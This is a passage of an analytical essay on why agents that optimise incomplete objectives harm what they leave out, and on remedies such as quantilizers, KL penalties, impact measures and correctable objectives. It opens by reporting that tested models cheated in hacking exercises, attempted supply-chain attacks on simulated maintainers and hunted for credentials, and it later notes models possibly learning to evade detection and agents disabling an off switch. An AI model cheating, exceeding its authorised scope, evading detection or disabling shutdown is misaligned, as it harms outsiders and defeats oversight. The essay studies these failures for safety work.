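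But a gap in the instructions does not by itself give an agent a reason to use it. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed the behaviour to persistent pursuit of the assigned objective. On that account, the incident resembles the case of the factory that forbade its scheduler to heat the river at one sensor. The agents left the forbidden systems alone and went after something else that could help with the task.

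AISI has also measured how often models cheat in its hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates don't rise steadily from one OpenAI model to the next. Sol's rate is lower than GPT-5.4's, even though METR found more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The two organisations used different tasks and prompts, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model.

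### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target relies on. The targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to a post by the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026).

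OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Socket gives figures from one of OpenAI's own tests, a simulation of 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

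Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on tasks where it has little to gain from going out of scope and get worse on tasks where it has more to gain. If most of OpenAI's simulated tasks were of the first kind, they would mainly show how a model behaves without a strong trade-off. AISI's simulations may have offered more to gain, for example if attacking an outsider could help with the task.

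Astra's higher frequency in AISI's test may also reflect skill more than willingness, depending on what AISI counted. For example, two models might each attempt an attack in 40 per cent of runs. If the older model succeeds in a quarter of its attempts and the newer one in three quarters, a test that counts only successful attacks will record them in 10 and 30 per cent of runs, although the models are equally willing. Comparing how often each model started an attack would help to separate skill from willingness. If skill explains the difference, the result would still support Russell's argument, because the newer model would have done more harm in the simulation without being any more willing to harm outsiders.

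The comparison also can't isolate the effect of capability, because OpenAI changed the training. It reports alignment improvements in everything from the training data to the grading of the model's work, and either change could make a model more or less likely to go out of scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR called for investigators to trace misbehaviour to the particular training runs that reinforced it. Such work could show whether training had rewarded agents for similar shortcuts, which counting violations in finished models cannot do. A falling count can also mislead, and METR warned in its post on Sol that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to avoid detection.

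## Aiming lower or optimising less

Russell's argument applies only to agents that optimise hard, so one remedy is to build agents that don't. A designer could give the agent a modest target that it can fully reach, or keep a demanding objective and limit how thoroughly the agent pursues it. Both approaches are attractive because the designer does not need to know which variables the objective leaves out.

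### Fifteen widgets

Stuart Armstrong had doubted that Russell's claim holds for objectives that ordinary values can satisfy. He examined the doubt with an AI that makes widgets and can choose among five policies:

| Policy | Widgets made |
|---|---|
| Build them the conventional way | 10 |
| Build them efficiently | 15 |
| Introduce innovative methods | 30 |
| Dominate the world's widget industry | 10,000 |
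| Take over the world and devote the universe to widgets | 10⁶⁰ |

An agent that maximises widgets prefers the last policy, and even one with a target of 10,000 widgets benefits from a lot of control over the world. An agent with a target of 15 appears to have no reason to go beyond the second policy.

Armstrong's answer is that it does have a reason if its output varies. Let v be the number of widgets, and let the agent's utility be −(v − 15)², which is highest when v is exactly 15. The expected utility then splits into two parts:

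E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The second part is zero when the average output is 15, which the agent can achieve by doing its job. The first part stays negative as long as output varies. If the standard deviation is 2 widgets, expected utility is −4, and cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 raises it to −0.01. The agent will therefore give up anything its objective leaves out to make output steadier.

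Output varies because of random events such as power cuts and late deliveries. The agent could guard against these by building excess capacity or taking control of its supply chains. In Armstrong's extreme version, it also removes any people who might get in the way, which could mean most people, since few nations would tolerate an AI that limited their power. The average output remains ordinary, but its variance is unusually low, and the agent may need unusual control over its surroundings to achieve this.

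Armstrong adds that the problem is not specific to a squared term, because a function that peaks at 15 will generally penalise spread around 15. The agent has less reason to reduce that spread if the function has a flat top. Suppose any output from 10 to 20 counts as complete success, and output follows a normal distribution around 15 with a standard deviation of 2. The agent then already succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time, and perfect control of its suppliers could add only 1.2 percentage points.

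Randomness also changes the case of the airport car. An instruction to arrive within 20 minutes removed any gain from driving faster than 90 km/h, but only because nothing could delay the car. With random delays that average two minutes and follow an exponential distribution, the chance of arriving on time depends on speed:

| Speed | Driving time | Chance of arriving within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
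| 90 km/h | 20 minutes | 0% |
| 120 km/h | 15 minutes | 91.8% |
| 180 km/h | 10 minutes | 99.3% |
| 240 km/h | 7.5 minutes | 99.8% |

The car with the deadline now drives at 240 km/h, just like the car that was told to hurry.

### Four buckets of water

Yudkowsky makes the same point about an agent that fills a cauldron. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so a fifth bucket adds nothing. But the agent still builds copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them malfunctions or something removes the water. It does so because it calculates that the copies raise its chance of success, and therefore its expected utility, from 0.999 to 0.9999.

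The article *Soft optimizer* describes an agent that only has to make sure at least one car is pink. If painting every car it can reach makes that slightly more likely, painting them all is the best plan. More generally, if using a little more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the agent will use all the energy available.

A small penalty in the objective can remove this pressure, because the agent has so little left to gain. When its chance of success is already 99.9 per cent, complete certainty would add only 0.001 to its score. If the objective subtracts more than 0.001 for each copy the agent builds, it will build none. If each copy cuts the chance of failure tenfold and the penalty is 0.0005 per copy, the agent will build one copy but not a second. Similarly, subtracting 0.02 percentage points from the car's score for each km/h would make it settle at just under 180 km/h.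 An objective without a ceiling, such as computing digits of pi, is much harder to restrain this way, since the gain from another power station may exceed any penalty the designer thought to include.

The penalty has to apply to whatever the agent would use. An objective that penalises electricity and water use doesn't stop the agent from locking people out of the workshop so that they can't empty the cauldron. A penalty on the agent's own energy use also fails if the agent can build helpers whose energy use doesn't count. And since better technology lets an agent do more with the same resources, a penalty that restrains a weak agent may not restrain a stronger one.

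A time limit can help too. An agent that must keep the cauldron full indefinitely has a reason to keep protecting it, but if the objective depends only on whether the cauldron is full at noon, the agent has no use for resources that arrive in the afternoon, just as Grace's chess player has no reason to start investing. A deadline doesn't rule out harmful actions that the agent can finish in time, so it protects less against a faster agent.

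### Agents that accept good enough

The cauldron agent has a modest utility function, but it still maximises the expected value of that function. A satisficer instead accepts any option that meets a set standard. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* illustrates the difference with an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. Once this agent is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected total is nine, so it has no reason to make more or to keep recounting the ones it has.

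If the cauldron agent accepted any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999, it could add four buckets and stop. But flooding the workshop would also meet that threshold. As Yudkowsky points out, a satisficer accepts extreme plans even though it does not seek them, so something else has to determine which acceptable plan it carries out.

A part of the satisficer that does optimise could determine which acceptable plan it chooses. Yudkowsky imagines a satisficer whose plans come from a subroutine that tries to use as little disk space as possible. If "fill the room with water" takes less space to store than "add four buckets and shut down safely", the subroutine proposes the flood and the satisficer accepts it. The satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the job, since a maximiser would very probably meet the standard. He says it isn't clear how to apply an instruction like "don't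 try so hard" to every part of an agent and every agent it builds.

These examples show that a satisficer isn't guaranteed to be safe, but they don't show that it will usually choose badly. A satisficer that checked ordinary plans first and stopped at the first acceptable one would add four buckets of water nearly every time. Its safety would depend on that search order, which the designer would have to preserve as the agent became more capable.

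The SatisfIA research project takes the idea further. Its *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that fulfil goals given as constraints, which the project calls aspirations, instead of maximising an objective function. For the widget factory, one constraint could be that *expected* output equals 15. This removes the incentive to reduce variance, because the constraint concerns only the average. But a factory that makes nothing half the time and 30 widgets the other half would also satisfy it, so a designer who wants to prevent this has to add a second constraint.

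### Quantilizers

A satisficer may choose any acceptable plan, however strange. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor to address this problem with a quantilizer, which starts from a trusted distribution of actions. The distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution exactly, and as q approaches zero it becomes more like a maximiser.

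Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can do. Here γ(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and c(a), which is never negative, is the harm from a that the objective leaves out.

1. The expected cost of following the trusted distribution is C = Σ γ(a)c(a).
2. The quantilizer discards some actions and divides the probabilities of the others by q so that they add up to 1. It therefore never takes an action with a probability above γ(a)/q.
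3. Its expected cost is at most Σ γ(a)c(a)/q, which equals C/q.

If q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the cost consists of, so it covers variables the designer never thought of. It also doesn't depend on how well the agent ranks its options. MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among the strategies that keep expected cost low in this sense.

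The delivery program shows when the worst case is likely. Suppose the firm uses its human planners' past schedules as the trusted distribution, and one schedule in 1,000 leaves a driver dangerously short of rest. Because less rest means more deliveries, those schedules will probably rank near the top. If they all fall within the top 1 per cent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose a dangerous schedule one day in ten. That is far more often than the human planners did, but a maximiser would choose a schedule with no rest every day, even one that no human planner would draw up.

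Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, has a similar guarantee. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n samples, so its probability of being selected is at most n times its probability in a single sample. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most n times that of a single sample. With 60,000 samples, this bound is useful only if the expected harm from a single sample is tiny.

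### What quantilizers give up

A quantilizer's limit on harmful actions applies equally to very good ones. If a human planner would come up with an excellent new schedule once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000. A quantilizer is therefore poorly suited to problems that people have no idea how to solve, such as curing a disease for which no ordinary approach works.

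The guarantee is also much weaker when the agent makes many separate choices, and MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a stock trader sells unusually heavily one day in ten. A single heavy day does no harm, but ten in a row crash the market. If the trader's days are independent, a crash happens in one in ten billion ten-day periods. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 instead chooses each morning from the trader's usual behaviour, and heavy selling always scores highest, it will sell heavily on all ten days and is certain to crash the market. Applying the quantilizer once, to complete ten-day plans, would keep the chance of a crash to at most one in a billion, but would also reduce the profit it could make.

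The limit on expected harm also depends on the trusted distribution. If that distribution's expected harm were 0.02 and the worst possible harm were 1, then q = 0.01 would give a limit of 2, which offers no protection because harm could never exceed 1 anyway. MIRI also reports poor behaviour where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The limit also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose half of a planner's ordinary decisions do five units of hidden good and the other half do five units of hidden harm. The average hidden cost is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher on the objective, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only harmful decisions. The limit holds if only the harm is counted, because the average cost is then 2.5 and the limit allows it to double to 5.

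MIRI argues in its summary that a quantilizer can avoid the satisficer's problem with delegation. If building a maximiser is bizarre under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well it scores. It was safe to assume that building one would be bizarre for humans in 2015. But many people now hand parts of their work to AI agents, so starting an AI agent would be ordinary under a distribution based on recent office work.

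It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls how to train one an open problem. For short pieces of text, one can approximate a quantilizer by sampling many answers from a model that imitates people and picking at random among the best. Samples are harder to get for a plan that takes months and involves thousands of decisions.

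### Penalties for moving away from a base policy

Developers of language models use a looser version of the same idea. They start with a base model, π₀, and train it to get a higher reward while subtracting a penalty for changing its behaviour. The trained model π maximises

E[U(π)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where U is the proxy reward and β determines how expensive it is to move. With a large β, the model stays close to its starting point. The reason for the penalty is that a reward model should be most accurate on answers like the ones it learned from.

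A KL penalty limits the average change in the logarithm of the probabilities, whereas a quantilizer limits the change in every probability. The difference is large for rare actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 from its trusted distribution and makes no action more than 100 times as likely. If a base model takes an action once in a trillion times, a policy that takes it 10 per cent of the time makes it 100 billion times as likely, but can have a KL divergence of only 2.4 from the base model.

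Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this gap can make the penalty fail completely. Like El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they split the proxy into true value and error, U = V + X. The result again depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x, as in a power law, and light-tailed otherwise.

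Their first theorem states that if the base model's reward is heavy-tailed, some other policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The policy behaves almost exactly like the base model, but it very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous reward. The following figures illustrate this for a power law in which the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³:

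| Reward threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | about 15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | about 15 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 | about 15 |

The rise in reward stays the same while the penalty almost disappears. Under an exponential distribution, where the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the same changes in probability would give a KL divergence of about 10 at every threshold, because extreme rewards are so rare that making them even slightly common is a large change.

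If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model must have almost the same average V. So the proxy reward can rise without limit while people get no benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though in their theorem the result is no worse than not optimising at all. Their first theorem also implies that if the harm from the base model's actions is heavy-tailed, some policies close to the base model do arbitrarily large harm on average. By contrast, a quantilizer's limit of C/q holds whatever the tails are like, provided C is finite.

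### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value rise without limit. To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models read) and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model.

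The rewards mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. Because random samples rarely contain the most extreme cases, the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every possible sequence, so heavier tails may exist.

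Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually falls, which should not happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think it falls because the errors depend on the true value, V. In their example, V follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy score is right on average for every value of V. The score is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. The highest-scoring answers are then mediocre ones whose errors happened to be large and positive, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average V back to zero.

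An omitted variable produces a more harmful kind of dependence. If the program can deliver more parcels only by cutting drivers' rest, the proxy most overrates the schedules that exhaust drivers. Light tails do not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for this reason, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

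The heavy-tail theorem also shows only that bad policies with a high score exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow, which might still produce a high true value. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, a method some developers use. Once the reward is large, the model can then gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

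A developer could avoid heavy tails by capping the reward. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can create a new omission. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw's finding that a KL penalty on an agent's actions can be ineffective. For example, a car that turns its wheel slightly at the wrong moment takes an almost normal action but ends up somewhere very unusual. Laidlaw proposes penalising changes in the situations the agent reaches instead. Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to that penalty if it uses KL divergence.

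### How much is the right amount

Early stopping is simpler than a penalty. The developer ends training while the system is still improving on its proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats both methods as ways to limit what the agent learns about its environment, and proves that some optimisation can be better than none. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

Their Theorem 3 uses a parameter λ for optimisation pressure. The agent starts from a uniform mix of the best uninformed policies, whose average value is the contemporary value V₀. It then maximises λ times the proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that mix. The theorem states that for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that much information about people's preferences gives a true value above V₀ at some positive λ. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes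 differ in true value.

The proof looks at what happens when λ increases slightly from zero:

1. Build a proxy that equals the true reward times a small number η, plus random noise that is independent of the true reward. A small enough η keeps the information below any limit.
2. A slight increase in λ makes policies with a high proxy score a little more likely. The noise favours good and bad policies equally, so on average only the true part has an effect.
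3. The true value therefore starts to rise at a rate equal to η times the variance in true value among the starting policies. This is positive, so a small enough λ gives a value above V₀.

The guaranteed improvement may be very small. With two equally likely policies worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. If η is 0.1, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increases the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.5001.

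A more serious limitation is that the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy exists. The proxy in the proof is noisy but has no systematic omission. A proxy that counts parcels and leaves out rest might do harm from the first step, as on the platform that began with all four attributes at 5, in which case it is better not to optimise it at all. Theorem 3 also gives no method for finding a good value of λ when one exists.

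In some cases a rough guess at when to stop optimising would be enough. On the recommendation platform that began with high diversity and well-being, stopping at any proxy score between 6 and 12 would give at least 94 per cent of the best attainable utility. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents left less room for error, because the true reward dropped sharply once their networks passed a certain size.

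Aouad and colleagues' 2026 model of training on human comparisons can be used to estimate the stopping point from the amount of feedback. The possible gain stops growing once the KL divergence reaches ln(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the relevant share of all possible answers. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of one in 1,000, that point is 6.4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,600 answers. If p is one in 100,000, it is 1.9, or the best of about 18. The developer knows M but has to estimate p, and the stopping point is very sensitive to p. The formula could also put that point too early where feedback on one answer carries over to others.

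The other option is to measure the true reward during training and stop when it begins to fall. Without a gold model, a company would have to ask people to judge samples regularly. If those judges see delivery times but not the drivers, they will report steady improvement until the drivers start to crash.

An agent can also keep searching after its training stops. If it retries a task until an attempt passes the test, it adds selection that the developer didn't account for in the stopping rule. Marklund and colleagues note that companies usually deploy systems with frozen parameters, which do not explicitly optimise an objective once they are in use, though they may behave as if they did. They leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

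## Supplying or protecting what the objective leaves out

Limiting how hard an agent optimises leaves its objective incomplete. Designers can also address the omitted variables directly by having the agent learn what people care about, penalising it for changing its surroundings, or repeatedly correcting its objective as it works.

### Learning the missing variables from behaviour

A human driver on the way to the airport considers danger, comfort and the law, even if the passenger asked only for speed. In 1998 Russell described inverse reinforcement learning, which *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) summarises as finding a reward function that explains an agent's observed behaviour.

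In the airport car example, a penalty of 7.5 seconds for every km/h made the car settle at 120 km/h. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the chosen speed to the penalty. If a human driver chooses 120 km/h, the learner infers that the driver considers an extra km/h about as bad as 7.5 extra seconds of travel.

The driver's choice doesn't show what that cost consists of. Suppose it is 3 seconds for fuel and 4.5 for danger. If charging an electric car is free, its best speed is then about 155 km/h. If all 7.5 seconds were for fuel, its best speed would be its maximum of 240 km/h. Records of ordinary trips fit both accounts equally well. As Stuart Armstrong notes, a reward function that gives every outcome the same score fits any behaviour, so the learner needs a further assumption to choose between candidates. Many algorithms prefer reward functions with few terms. Armstrong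 objects that having too few terms is part of the original problem, though he admits that with more terms the learner also counts drivers' mistakes and biases as preferences.

Armstrong also points out that a learner cannot tell how much a variable matters if the variable never changed in the examples. If the records contain no fatal crashes, and no drivers who slowed down to avert one, the weight on passengers' survival could be anything, because every weight fits the records equally well, and adding a million more ordinary trips would not change that. He suggests asking people about candidate variables, or collecting examples from very different situations, including hypothetical ones. He expects questions to work for something simple, such as a beating heart, but not for something as complicated as health.

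### Keeping the agent uncertain

If the evidence fits several objectives, the agent does not have to settle on one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human observes the parameters that determine it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Russell, found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that in larger versions of the game the human's best strategy includes actions that teach the robot. In recent versions, such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot assigns a probability to each candidate goal and updates the probabilities after every human action.

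Suppose the delivery program can cut an hour of a driver's rest to deliver 20 more parcels. It assigns a 10 per cent chance that the firm values that hour as much as 1,000 parcels, and a 90 per cent chance that the firm does not value it at all. Asking a manager would mean delivering one parcel fewer.

| What the program does | Expected value, in parcels |
|---|---|
| Cuts the hour | 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −80 |
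| Leaves the schedule alone | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 |

So the program asks, and it also has a reason to accept correction, because a manager's order to stop is evidence that the plan scores badly on their shared objective.

This protection depends on the list of candidate objectives. With these numbers, the program stops asking once it puts the chance that rest matters below about one in 1,000. If no candidate includes rest, that chance is zero and no evidence can raise it, so the program cuts rest without asking, just as it would if it had no uncertainty about the objective.

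According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), early experiments used around ten or fewer reward parameters and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons, whereas its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Identifying one of these would take about 1,330 bits if all were equally likely, so an agent can now be uncertain about a great deal. But even a set of goals that large can leave out something a person needs, such as rest.

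A related method, inverse reward design, treats the designer's written objective as evidence about the true one. The agent considers every objective that agrees with the written one in the training environment, where the designer tested it. In the factory's records, the river never warmed by more than a degree, so an objective that counts the river's temperature and one that ignores it agree almost perfectly. The agent therefore treats the temperature's weight as unknown rather than zero, and a cautious agent would avoid heating the river because it doesn't know how much harm that would do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that the method assumes the written objective is correct in the training environment. The method would not help drivers whose rest the program was already cutting there.

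### Clues in the surroundings

People's surroundings also show what they care about. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which visitors know not to knock down because someone clearly put effort into building it. In another example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path would break a vase. The robot assumes that Alice has been acting in the room for some time according to an unknown reward function, and works out which reward functions would explain the room's current state. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* explains that if Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it already. Similarly, a basket of apples near a tree suggests that she wants the robot to pick apples.

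This method can learn from an unchanged variable only if people could have changed it. The intact vase is informative because Alice walks past it every day and could have broken it. No manager had a way to heat the river, so its normal temperature isn't evidence that anyone cares about it. The method is therefore least useful for effects that only a very capable agent could produce.

Inferring what people want from the robot's starting surroundings also takes a lot of computation. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* notes that the robot has to simulate every possible history that could have led to what it sees, which is feasible only in very small worlds. The paper uses learned features to extend the method to harder tasks. Krakovna and colleagues also expect the robot to interfere with changes that other people make, because it treats its starting surroundings as the way people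 want things.

### Penalising change

A designer who can't list what people value can penalise the agent for changing things in general. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent's reward at each step is

r − β·d,

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets the price of moving it. A robot told to make an omelette still breaks eggs, because the reward is worth more than the penalty. A robot told to cross a room walks around the vase, because breaking it would save only a moment.

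Their measure of d is called relative reachability. For each possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could get there from the baseline and from the current state, and it averages the reductions. They tested it in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. An agent without a penalty took the short route. An agent penalized only for being unable to restore the baseline exactly also took it, because both pushes make that impossible. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because that rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, and the agent with this penalty took the longer route.

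Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure change by its effect on the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(a) be the score the agent could achieve on goal i after action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / ΣQᵢ(∅),

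where R is its ordinary reward and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Breaking the vase would change these scores to 10, 4 and 9, and walking around it would change them to 9.8, 9.9 and 10. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.16 for breaking the vase and 0.01 for walking around it. The agent breaks the vase only if the shortcut is worth at least 0.15 more than walking around it.

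The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their gridworlds. They explain that very different goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

### What to compare with

The penalty needs a baseline, and each obvious choice gives the agent a new reason to do something unwanted:

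| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when it began | It prevents changes that other people want |
| Inaction | How things would be if it had never acted | It undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had skipped its latest action | It ignores harm that doing nothing would also cause |

Krakovna and colleagues showed the first problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent whose penalty used the starting state as its baseline therefore took the dish off the belt. Without any penalty, the agent left the dish alone most of the time, so the safety measure made it behave worse.

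The second problem appeared when the belt carried a vase towards a drop and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a change and is penalized. The agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. Similarly, an agent that cured a patient would be penalized for as long as the patient lived.

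The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. To catch delayed harm, the agent has to project forward the results of both acting and doing nothing. With this baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, the agent avoided the unwanted behaviour in all three gridworlds. But Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of eight values of β in each world using a hidden score that included the side effect. A designer who doesn't know what the objective leaves out has no such score. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a case where the baseline fails. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

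Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects someone to switch it off could keep its abilities by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In a test with an off switch and the inaction baseline, the versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while those that also penalised gains left it alone. Penalising gains should also discourage an agent from gathering resources, which is how Russell's problem spreads beyond a few variables. But it also gives the agent less reason to make improvements people would welcome.

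A more basic problem, which *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises against attainable utility preservation, is that the penalty protects the agent's own options. If the factory's scheduler can replace an exhausted worker within an hour, exhausting that worker hardly changes what the scheduler can achieve, so the penalty is close to zero. A more capable agent may also find plans whose gains outweigh the penalty. The paper instead proposes first ruling out actions that exceed a limit on harm to the people affected, then letting the agent's objective choose among the rest. This requires the designer to specify what counts as harm.

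### If the agent could leave everything else alone

Suppose a penalty worked perfectly and the agent never changed an omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in their Proposition 2 that any gain in the proxy would then be an equal gain for people, provided the proxy is people's own utility function with each omitted attribute set to its starting value. Because those attributes never move, this proxy equals true utility in every state the agent can reach.

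Holding the omitted attributes fixed prevents helpful trades as well as harmful ones. On the recommendation platform that began with all four attributes at 2, the agent would stop once it had used up the spare room, and utility would end at 17.6, compared with 14.1 for the unrestricted agent. But the platform that began with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 7 has no spare room. The agent could do nothing useful there, and utility would stay at 16 although 20 is possible.

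Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Existing impact measures try to do this by limiting how much the robot changes the world as a whole.

### Revising the objective as the agent works

The second platform can reach 20 if people change the objective along the way. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then gives the agent a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the agent off.

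Without further assumptions, the best result that can be guaranteed is zero gain, by switching the agent off immediately (Proposition 3). In the worst case, the agent raises revenue by a thousandth of a unit and lowers well-being by a thousand units before the first inspection. The model allows this because revenue, the proxy, has still gone up.

They therefore assume an efficient agent, one that never changes the attributes more than its proxy score requires. The agent may still reduce well-being, but only to raise revenue or engagement. By Theorem 3, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where an extra unit of resources currently does people the most good. Close to the starting state, any increase in this proxy also increases utility, because the agent moves resources from where people value them less to where they value them more.

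On the second platform, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity at the start, so the right initial proxy is the same incomplete one that eventually lowered utility to 14.1. Stopping the agent when its proxy score reaches 10 leaves utility at its maximum of 20.

The guarantee holds only near the state where the person chose the proxy, so the agent must not move far from that state between inspections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as a requirement that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react. Suppose a manager inspects the platform once a week. If the proxy score rises by one point a week, the agent can overshoot the best state by at most one point, which lowers utility by about 0.1. If the score rises by 12 points a week, it goes from 2 to 14 before the first inspection. By then, utility has risen to 20 and fallen back to 16. A faster agent needs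 more frequent inspections, and a fast enough agent would need them more often than people can do them.

Theorem 3 also stops helping when too many attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. Proposition 5 avoids this problem by combining revision with the restriction from Proposition 2. At each inspection, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the agent holds all the others fixed. The next table is an added example with the platform's usual limit, assuming that the agent finishes each trade before the next inspection.

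| After inspection | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best state the constraint allows. The procedure requires an agent that can leave unmentioned attributes alone, which they acknowledge is hard to build. The person must also see every attribute and know how much each one currently matters. If drivers' rest was left out because nobody thought of it, the person may not think to check it either.

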